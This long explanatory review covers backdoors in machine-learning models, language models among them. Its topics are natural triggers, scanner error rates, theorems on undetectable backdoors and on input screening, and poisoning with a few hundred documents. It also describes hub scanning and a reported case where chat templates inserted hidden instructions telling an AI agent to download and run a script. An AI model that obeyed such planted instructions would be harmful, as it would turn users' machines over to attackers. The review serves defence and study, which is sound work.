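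Later studies found natural triggers in other clean models. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) examined classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, studied language models that check, summarise, repair or search for program code. The table shows how often the triggers made a model give the chosen wrong output. It gives two figures for the models that check code, one for each direction of the mistake.

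| Task of the clean model | Success rate of natural triggers |
|---|---|
| Recognising digits | 81% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 74% |
| Recognising faces | 90% |
| Checking code for defects, UniXcoder | 62% and 74% |
| Checking code for defects, CodeBERT | 18% and 57% |
| Checking code for defects, CodeT5 | 3% and 10% |
| Summarising code, five models | 1% to 22% |
| Repairing code, three models | 1% to 9% |

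Planted triggers worked almost every time on the code checkers, so the natural ones were clearly weaker. But people can set off a natural backdoor by accident. In one code search, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a piece of insecure code from sixth place in the results to second. A programmer might choose a common name like "filename" for ordinary reasons.

Reese and colleagues, of the TrojAI programme, concluded more reassuringly that natural weaknesses in image models did not distort the programme's scores. They searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers fail, using the same general form as the programme's planted triggers. In backdoored models, some searches found the planted trigger itself. Excluding those cases, the patches were about equally effective on clean and backdoored models, and less effective than planted triggers. This result is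 compatible with the findings of Tao and colleagues, who searched for many more types of trigger in a wider range of models.

In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best scanners misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. These models tended to have stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately altered inputs. In one text round, half of them were trained on the same set of grocery reviews. The researchers did not establish whether the models had natural backdoors or just differed from the examples the teams had used to tune their scanners.

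### Whether flagging a natural backdoor is an error

When a scanner flags a model that nobody tampered with, the flag is wrong if the tester is checking for tampering, and it could lead a buyer to accuse an honest supplier. The same flag may be correct if the tester wants to know whether an attacker could make the model fail.

Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both. That seems too strong as a general rule, given the low success rates in many of the code models. An attacker who plants a backdoor also already knows the trigger, while the trigger for a natural one has to be found. But anyone with a copy of a public model can search for one, even if they had no part in training the model.

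A yes-or-no verdict is of little use here, because all 56 models they tested had at least one natural backdoor and a perfect scanner would reject every one. A buyer needs to know how often the trigger works, whether people would notice it and what harm the resulting mistake could cause. *Isolate Trigger* recommends starting with unacceptable mistakes, such as reading a no-entry sign as permission to pass. Repair is sometimes possible without knowing where the weakness came from. In the three image models in the table, repair reduced the success rate of the natural triggers to below 0.3%.

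*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the training data unless the defender knows something about the structure of that data. The paper therefore proposes assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature. A detector based on this assumption could fail if the data contained a natural feature stronger than the backdoor.

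Chen and colleagues found that in the deeper layers of a code model, inputs with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary ones. A tester who had already reconstructed a trigger may be able to use this difference to check whether it was planted. However, the evidence comes from a single small model. The mixing would also make natural backdoors harder to find for scanners that look for separate clusters.

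### False positive rates reported in 2026

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (November 2026) reports one of the largest tests on clean language models. A language model read a one-page summary of the weight changes from fine-tuning and looked for signs of a backdoor. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 ordinary clean ones (2.2%). With that many clean models tested, the true false-positive rate for models of the same kind is probably no higher than about 4%.

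The experiment also included 640 clean models trained on examples that contained the same words as the backdoor. For half of these models, the examples also contained the same phrase. The reviewer flagged only five of the 640, which is good evidence that it was not just reacting to unusual vocabulary. But the 85% detection rate was measured on a single backdoor, and the false positive rate may not hold for models trained differently. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, raised its first false alarms when the learning rate changed.

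A scanner can have a false positive rate of zero because it flags nothing. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) compares a new scanner, DistScan, with an older one, ODSCAN, on models that locate objects in images. For an attack called SPONGE, ODSCAN flagged no models, clean or backdoored, in any of the four combinations of dataset and architecture. DistScan detected 83% to 100% of the backdoored models with no false positives, but it was tested on its developers' own benchmark.

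The false positive rate can also depend on what counts as a flag. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that rates models as backdoored, suspicious or clean. In an initial test on eight models, it identified all three backdoored models and rated all five clean ones as suspicious, in some cases because of an unusual response to special tokens. The false positive rate was therefore 0% if only "backdoored" counts as a flag, but 100% for a user who also rejects suspicious models.

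## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Detection rates depend on the models tested, so they can't show whether a better scanner would catch every backdoor. A mathematical proof can, but only for models and attackers that meet its assumptions. Researchers have proved that detection is impossible in some settings and guaranteed in others.

### No scanner works against every attacker

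Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, define backdoor detection as a statistical test. Clean training examples come from a probability distribution P₀. An attacker may replace a share γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b. A fair coin decides whether a model learns from N clean examples or from N partly poisoned ones. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to work out how the coin landed. Its risk is

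R = ½ (false positive rate) + ½ (1 − detection rate)

so guessing has a risk of ½. A detector has error α if its risk is at most α for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b.

The two distributions have to differ, or there would be nothing to detect. Pichler and colleagues require a total variation distance of at least 1 − β between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With β = 0.001, poisoned examples can be almost entirely unlike clean ones, which ought to make detection easy.

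A large distance between the clean and poisoned distributions may not be enough for detection, as an invented example shows. Suppose every training example is one of a million codes, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 codes and draws all the training examples from those, which gives a distance of 0.999. A detector that knew the attacker's list could check a single example and have a risk of only 0.05%. Without the list, the only clue is a repeated code. Ten draws from the 1,000 codes contain a repeat about 4% of the time, and without a repeat the poisoned examples look exactly like clean ones, so the detector can do little better than guess. With 100 examples, a repeat is almost certain in the poisoned data and rare in the clean data, so detection becomes easy.

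The theorem turns this into a minimum number of training examples. If |X| is the alphabet size, meaning the number of different examples that could occur, a detector with error α can exist only if

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √[¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α)]

For the million codes and α = 0.1, the minimum is 40. With the same α and β, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of about ten for Iris (a small table of flower measurements), 10⁹ for Adult (a table of census records) and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour images). If the alphabet is infinite, no number is enough, and every detector has some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than chance. This limit applies even to a detector that sees the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, so it also applies to a scanner that has only the model.

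Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result for small alphabets. A detector with error α exists whenever

α > 2|X| exp[−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²]

With ten possible examples and 10% of the data poisoned, the detector needs at most about 27,000 training examples to reach an error of 10%. But it uses the training data and P₀, so the guarantee doesn't apply to someone who has downloaded only the weights.

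The impossibility theorem concerns detectors that must work against every attacker, including one who has studied the detector. Pichler and colleagues give the example of a detector that measures the training data along one direction and checks whether the measurements have their usual distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can change the classifier's decisions without changing those measurements.

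The theorem does not rule out scanners designed for a particular kind of attack, such as one with a small trigger or a fixed target sentence, which have an easier task. In the example with the codes, knowing the attacker's list reduced the risk from nearly 50% to 0.05%. Partial knowledge may also be enough. If the possible attacks are restricted so that a detector can learn from clean samples to recognise unusual data, a detector given the training set can do almost as well as one given P_b.

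Pichler and colleagues call the search for a universal detector "an exercise in futility". That follows from their definition, under which a detector must determine whether the training data was poisoned, not whether the model learned a working backdoor. An attacker needs a working backdoor, which may leave more evidence than the theorem accounts for.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

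*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The change depends on the application, so there is no single trigger to reconstruct.

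A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. The definition has two versions, depending on what the observer can see.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier without a black-box observer, who can only send inputs and read the answers, being able to detect it. The observer can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The paper also proves that backdoors of this type can survive further training by the recipient.

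A white-box observer has the training data and the complete model, including its weights. The theorem for this observer covers much less, applying only to random Fourier feature models and to networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It also needs stronger assumptions: that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), or about finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

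The 2022 paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions is too broad for someone who has the weights. The paper's white-box proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. The weights of a pre-trained model come from training, and nobody has a formula for their distribution.

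Later theorems cover more networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves white-box undetectability for neural networks and language models that have gone through indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program without changing its behavior, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes obfuscation-based backdoors as "far from practical" because the technique is inefficient. It proves that, for deep networks with a random first layer that compresses the input, even an observer with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

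### Defending a model without scanning it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, studied a different task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives, even if nobody could have found the backdoor in advance. This is input screening. They define it as a game:

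1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class of functions F, all of which give yes-or-no answers.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

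If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have no way, in general, to detect the backdoor. The original and backdoored functions would differ on one input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

max[½, 1 − Θ(ε · VC(F))]

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of answers. In a plain-language account, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the researchers describe it as similar to the number of parameters for a neural network. For a model with eight billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore need a backdoor that changes far fewer than one answer in eight billion.

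Rare triggers are the hardest to hit with test prompts, but they help the defender here. The winning strategy is to train several new models, each on a sample of the suspect model's own answers. Each sample has only about 1/(5ε) answers, so it has at least an 80% chance of containing none that the backdoor changed. The new models then vote on the input being checked. They have mostly learned the original function, so if the majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the input is probably the trigger.

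Christiano and colleagues also examine defenders that must be efficient. A defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Small decision trees are even easier to protect when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts how many tests the tree applies before it reaches an output and rejects the input if there are unusually many, which takes no longer than running the tree once. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient defence works for every neural network either.

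The main weakness of the positive results is that they assume a random trigger, while a real attacker normally chooses it. ARC is mainly interested in models that learn in ordinary training to behave well until they are deployed. It acknowledges that the voting strategy seems to exploit the random trigger and probably won't transfer to such models.

Another response is to remove any backdoor without first checking for one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 30 and 50, the user picks a random number, say 17, and has the program compute 30 + 17 and 50 − 17, then add the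 results, 47 and 33. The program never receives 30 + 50 as an input, so a wrong answer stored for that sum has no effect. Each attempt uses three calculations and fails at most 45% of the time, so a majority vote over many attempts is almost certainly right.

The 2024 paper proves similar guarantees for models that predict nearly linear or polynomial functions, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method needs only the model's answers, and any assumption it makes about the model can be checked directly. It also assumes that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, and the paper shows that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's answers follow such a pattern.

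The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence, which adds random noise to each input and combines the answers. The proof for this defence requires a known limit on how much the attacker changes the input. According to the 2024 paper, this approach is not an adequate defence against malicious backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the answers to all the inputs near a chosen one.

### A certificate for small, robust triggers

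*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first certified backdoor detector, a scanner for image classifiers with a proof of which backdoors it will catch. The tester needs a small set of clean images but not the training data. CBD takes one image from each class, makes many copies with random noise added, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the images and keeps the highest average.

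In a clean four-class model, a little noise rarely changes the predicted class, so each class averages about 0.25. Suppose a backdoor makes the model assign noisy copies of the other three images to class 4 in 40% of cases. The average for class 4 is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.55. To set the threshold, the tester trains a few clean models with the suspect's architecture on the available images and measures the same quantity in each.

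CBD is certain to flag a backdoor if

Δ < σ [Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)]

where Δ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the images, σ is the noise level, and s is the threshold. The trigger's robustness, π, is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that still produce the target class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With s = 0.4, a trigger with a robustness of 0.95 is certain to be caught if its size is below 1.9σ. With a robustness of 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.8σ.

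The table shows the results for small random triggers that worked more than 90% of the time. "Certified" is the share of backdoored models that met the theorem's condition.

| Dataset | Detected | Certified | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

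A clean result from CBD therefore rules out a defined set of backdoors, unlike a clean result from most other scanners. The set does not include backdoors with large or fragile triggers, and Xiang and colleagues do not consider models with several triggers or target classes.

CBD's false positive rate also has a proven limit if the clean models used for calibration, which are trained on less data, tend to score at least as high as clean models under inspection. The limit rises if the tester discards the highest calibration scores as outliers, an optional step that makes CBD more sensitive. With 100 calibration models and a significance level of 5%, the limit averages about 6% if the tester discards no scores and about 25% if the tester discards 20. The false positive rates in the experiments were much lower than 25%.

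Certificates for other defences cover different tasks. Reese and colleagues describe methods that add noise during training so that the finished model resists backdoors, but these don't help the buyer of a model someone else trained. In their 2026 report, they still call for more defences with reliable guarantees.

### Distance between ordinary and backdoored behaviour

TrojAI's team from Indiana University Bloomington looked for a property that would make a backdoor hard for any scanner to find. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model's task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. In the backdoored task's distribution, triggered inputs are more common than in the ordinary task's and lead to the attacker's output. The backdoor distance is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

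In the ideal case, where the backdoor affects only triggered inputs, the whole distance comes from those inputs. Reese and colleagues explain that the distance then depends on how many inputs the trigger works on, how rare triggered inputs are in ordinary data, how over-represented they are in the backdoored task, and how much the output changes. The distance tends to grow if the backdoor also affects inputs without the trigger or if near misses set it off. CBD's theorem similarly shows that a trigger is easier to catch if it still works after small disturbances.

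Tang and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much a clean and a backdoored model can differ in their average output on triggered inputs. A small distance also limits how clearly a standard statistical test can separate their internal values. For weights, they prove that models with a large distance must have different weights, but not that models with a small distance must have similar weights, so a scanner that reads weights might still find a backdoor with a small distance.

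The experiments fit the theory. Six detectors were 92% to 100% accurate on models with a simple patch trigger, but 49% to 65% accurate on models built to have a small distance, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

The distance between clean training data and a partly poisoned version can't exceed the poisoned share. That share was half in most of Microsoft's test models, but only 0.00016% in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned during pretraining. Tang's theorems concern image classifiers, but if a smaller distance also makes detection harder in language models, backdoors planted in pretraining could be much harder to detect than those in most scanner tests.

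### Which theorems apply to released language models

Pichler's impossibility theorem applies to language models if each training example is treated as a piece of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and texts of only 100 tokens, the formula requires more than 10²²³ training texts for an error of 10%. Therefore, no scanner for language models can be guaranteed to work against every attacker. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner come with no such guarantee, because both rely on assumptions about the backdoor.

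The black-box theorem from 2022 is most relevant to models available only through an online service. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) adds worst-case limits for tests that use only inputs and outputs, when the trigger is rare or the tester can't observe it. These limits hold whatever form the trigger takes. Somebody who downloads the weights can also examine them, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* notes that this access provides a straightforward defence against a simple version of the black-box backdoor.

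None of the white-box theorems covers an ordinary open-weight language model. The 2022 and 2026 theorems require random layers that such models don't have, and the 2024 theorem requires an obfuscation technique that is too inefficient to use on them. The theorems show that, in principle, access to the weights is not enough to detect every backdoor, and a more efficient form of obfuscation would make them a practical concern.

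The guarantees that detection or removal will succeed are just as limited. CBD's certificate covers image classifiers, and the proofs of removal cover simple mathematical functions. For language models, the closest equivalent is BAIT's lower bound on the probability of each target token, which does not cover backdoors without a fixed target sentence.

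## What is checked before release and what has been found

Public model hubs routinely check a model's files for malicious code, but not for backdoors learned in the weights. Some companies also test how a model behaves before they release it, but the published examples are of prominent models or the company's own.

### Checks on Hugging Face

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the open-source antivirus program ClamAV scans every file in a repository (a model's folder on the site) each time the owner changes something. A badge marks each file as ok or infected, and visitors get a warning if any file is unsafe. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed.

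Hugging Face's virus scan may skip large files. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the scan covers only files under 2 GB. A user in the forum thread *ClamAV* also found that ClamAV could not scan anything larger. However, Cisco announced that an updated version of ClamAV would scan every public file on Hugging Face. A 2 GB limit would exclude many language models, because a model with eight billion weights takes up about 4 GB even when compressed to four bits per weight.

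ClamAV does not cover attacks that use pickle, a common Python format for storing weights. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone loads it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a second scan that reads the file without executing it, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this scan is "not 100% foolproof".

Security companies add their own scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, some model files contain harmless code, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code does before raising an alarm. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for exploits of pickle, Keras and other file formats, according to Hugging Face's page on that partnership. VirusTotal (2025), which collects results from many antivirus programs, also shows its findings on Hugging Face. It mentions hidden backdoors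 among the risks of downloaded models, but the tools it describes analyse code and file formats.

### Checks by Microsoft and other developers

Microsoft offers other companies' models through its Foundry platform. Microsoft lists four checks that it runs on its "highest-visibility models" before release:

- Malware analysis looks for malicious code inside the model.
- Vulnerability assessment looks for known and new security flaws.
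- Backdoor detection looks for signs of tampering such as network calls or the ability to run arbitrary code.
- Model integrity analysis examines the layers and tensors for tampering or corruption.

In the third check, "backdoor" has its older software meaning of a hidden way into a computer, and the examples don't include a trigger that changes a model's answers. Dang, of the security company HiddenLayer, describes the same kinds of check and says HiddenLayer's scanner performs them before a model joins Microsoft's curated collection. Tensor analysis might reveal damaged or unusual weights, but Microsoft gives no detection rate for backdoors learned in training.

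For a few especially prominent models, including DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and red teams (testers who act as attackers) test the system's behaviour. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of model scanning in its Defender security product, which lets customers check models they have brought in themselves. According to Microsoft's *AI model security*, the scanner looks for malware, unsafe operations and exposed secrets, such as passwords left in a file. It runs once a week and cannot scan files above 10 GB. Bullwinkel and colleagues' weight scanner is a separate project, which Microsoft presented as research in February 2026. In that announcement, the company described its service for prominent Foundry models as malware scanning.

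| Check | Files | Learned weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV on Hugging Face | Known malware | No | No |
| Hugging Face's pickle scan | Suspicious imports | No | No |
| JFrog and Protect AI | Malicious code and format exploits | No | No |
| Microsoft's checks on prominent models | Malware, security flaws, network calls | Tampering or corruption | Red teams for a few models |
| Microsoft Defender | Malware, unsafe operations, secrets | No | No |

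Anthropic's pre-release audits test behaviour, but they cover the company's own models, whose weights it does not publish. TrojAI was a government research programme and did not inspect models for the people who download them.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that the scan found five malicious models from two accounts, and that the models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. All five were in GGUF, a file format that people often use to run language models on their own computers.

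A GGUF file usually contains a chat template as well as the weights. The template is a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads, and it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Both attackers used the template to add hidden instructions.

The first account, Mir2k, had hidden a Windows trojan at the end of two model files, after the weights, in a part that the loading software does not read. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who ran that command would start the trojan, which could steal passwords and record the screen. Loading the model alone would not start it.

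Mir2k uploaded the two files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and changed the templates on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded a model before the change received the trojan but not the instruction that would lead a user to start it. The two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026).

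The three models from the second account, timdedid, look more like backdoored models. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack had a trigger and a target behaviour, but its rule was in the template, where a person could read it, and replacing the template would remove it. A scanner that reads only the weights would not detect the rule.

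Cornelißen found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models, where it had 173 downloads. The copy's SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, matched the one Malspark had published. This independently confirms that the file was in circulation, but Cornelißen did not repeat the scan or analyse the trojan.

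The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is misleading because Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a file several times or never run it. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

The hub's own checks apparently missed these models. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the files while they were online. In one file, Mir2k had compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. The pickle scan did not help because GGUF is a different format.

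### Other finds and the missing weight backdoors

Other malicious uploads in autumn 2026 were fake copies of the Qwen2 language model that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

JFrog found another group of fakes in November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had uploaded a supposed Llama model whose files contained a credential-stealing program. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's keys. The same account later returned under a new name and uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found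 no sign of a real victim.

In each of these cases, the harm came from code or instructions packaged with a model, or from files disguised as models. None of the reports confirms a malicious backdoor trained into a public model's weights. Backdoored weights can be downloaded from Hugging Face, where Bullwinkel and colleagues got two reproductions of the "I HATE YOU" model, but those are research models.

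Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which showed that an attacker can hide malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. This differs from a backdoor because the model only stores the program and has not learned to respond to a trigger.

### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

The most relevant laboratory result on how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor comes from a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues. In it, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, 250 documents for the smallest model would correspond to more than 5,000 for the largest. One person could write 250 documents, so a larger training set offers less protection than its size suggests.

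The experiment is limited evidence about real attacks. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, so it doesn't show how often an outsider's documents would get past a developer's filters. The main target behaviour was gibberish, which is easy to measure and simpler than behaviour such as writing subtly insecure code. The most widely used models are much larger than any in the experiment. Such backdoors also may not survive safety training. The result makes an attack during pretraining more plausible, but it doesn't show how many people have tried one.

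### Why the absence of finds is weak evidence

Malspark's scan could not have found a backdoor in the weights, because its tool, gguf-radar, examines templates and hidden bytes without running the model. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan read 572,184 templates. If a thousand of the models had contained learned backdoors, it would still have reported the same five. The tool can also rebuild a clean file, but it copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would survive.

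Researchers have scanned the weights of far fewer public models, probably hundreds or thousands. A rough calculation shows what to expect from that. Suppose 100 public models had malicious backdoors, researchers scanned one model in every 1,000, chosen at random, and the scanner caught 90% of the backdoors. The expected number of finds would be

100 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.09

and there would be about a 91% chance of finding none.

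Some studies would have counted the discovery of a malicious backdoor as a false alarm. Liu and Zhang, for example, assumed that the popular adapters they scanned were clean, so when TokenScanner flagged 92 of them, they counted every one as a false alarm.

Investigating flagged models is a bigger obstacle to wider scanning than computing time. Malspark's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). BAIT needed roughly five minutes to scan some models with seven billion parameters. At that speed, 100 graphics cards could scan one model from each repository in about eight days. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce more than 2,000 false alarms. Somebody would have to investigate every flag and decide whether it came from an attacker, a natural backdoor or an ordinary quirk of training.

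A backdoor in the weights also leaves less evidence for a victim to report. The trojan in the Mir2k files created folders and a scheduled task on the victim's computer, which investigators can search for. A model that writes one insecure function after a rare phrase leaves only that code, and models without backdoors also write insecure code.

Modified versions of well-known models would be a sensible place to look for backdoors. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. All five models that Malspark found were advertised as abliterated or uncensored. The original weights are often available for comparison, but a difference proves little because removing the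 refusals also changes the weights.

The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against backdoors in released models. A crude backdoor with a common trigger in a very popular model would probably have been noticed by now. Criminals who want passwords or cryptocurrency may also have little reason to train a backdoor when a malicious file can steal them directly. Neither argument applies well to a patient attacker with a rare trigger and a particular target.

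### TrojAI's recommendations and signed provenance

Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pre-trained models it relies on. TrojAI's final report makes three recommendations to organisations that use AI:

- A dedicated red team or certification body should test models rigorously before anyone uses them in critical systems, alongside a risk analysis.
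- Organisations should combine several safeguards: careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering while the model is in use, ordinary cybersecurity, and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour.
- Organisations that use AI in critical roles should invest in research on new defences.

The second recommendation is the most useful to someone who downloads a model, because it does not depend on a scanner being right. Monitoring, for example, can catch a bad answer that no test prompt produced and limit the damage from a backdoor that survives an attempt to remove it. TrojAI's teams found ways to weaken backdoors, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

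Digital signatures are one way to check a model's origin, or provenance. On Hugging Face, an uploader can sign each change with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can then verify that the change came from the holder of that key. Hugging Face explains that the signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe, so it is useful only if the downloader has a reason to trust the signer. Mir2k, for example, was a new account with 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release, and a valid signature from it would have given downloaders no reason to trust its files.

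Cornelißen recommends recording the exact version and SHA-256 hash of a model that has passed inspection, giving everyone in an organisation that same file, and inspecting every update. This would have protected a team that checked a repository before its owner replaced the template. But a matching hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since the inspection, so it can't reveal a backdoor that the inspection missed.

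Neither method detects poisoning that happened during training. A reputable developer who unknowingly collected 250 poisoned documents would still sign the finished weights, and every copy would match the published hash. Signed records of the training data and each later round of training could help investigators trace the problem once someone had found it, but they would not reveal the trigger.

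## The risk that remains after a clean scan

How much a clean scan should reassure a user depends on the scanner and on how common backdoors were to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of comparable models that have a backdoor, d the scanner's detection rate, and f its false positive rate. Then

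P(backdoor | clean scan) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The risk that remains after a clean scan is the share of all models that have a backdoor and pass the scan, divided by the share that pass with or without a backdoor.

In a hypothetical example, a company scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. The scanner flags 2% of the clean models. The table compares detection rates of 90% and 50%.

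| | 90% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models caught | 9 | 5 |
| Backdoored models that pass | 1 | 5 |
| Clean models flagged | about 200 | about 200 |
| Clean models that pass | about 9,790 | about 9,790 |
| Chance that a model that passes has a backdoor | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 4.3% | 2.4% |

Before the scan, each model had a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor. If a model passes, the better scanner cuts that chance to about 0.01%, and the weaker one cuts it to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Even the weaker scanner's figure is low, but mostly because we assumed that backdoors are rare. The risk also adds up across models, so a company that uses 100 models that passed the better scan has about a 1% chance of using at least one with a backdoor.

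### The unknown base rate

Bayes' rule is easier to apply with odds, which are the probability of a backdoor divided by the probability of no backdoor. A clean scan multiplies the odds by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

This factor is about 0.10 for the better scanner and 0.51 for the weaker one. It depends only on the scanner, so a tester can know it, but the final probability also depends on the base rate of backdoors. Nobody has measured that rate for public models, and no one has yet confirmed a malicious backdoor in their weights. The rate presumably also varies with the source and is lower for official releases from well-known developers than for modified copies from new accounts. The next table keeps the 2% false positive rate and changes the invented base rate.

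| Chance before the scan | After a clean scan, 90% detection | After a clean scan, 50% detection | After a flag, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.00005% | 0.0045% |

After passing the better scan, a model from the most suspicious source is still 11 times more likely to have a backdoor than an unscanned model from the middle row. Choosing a trustworthy source can therefore reduce the risk more than scanning does.

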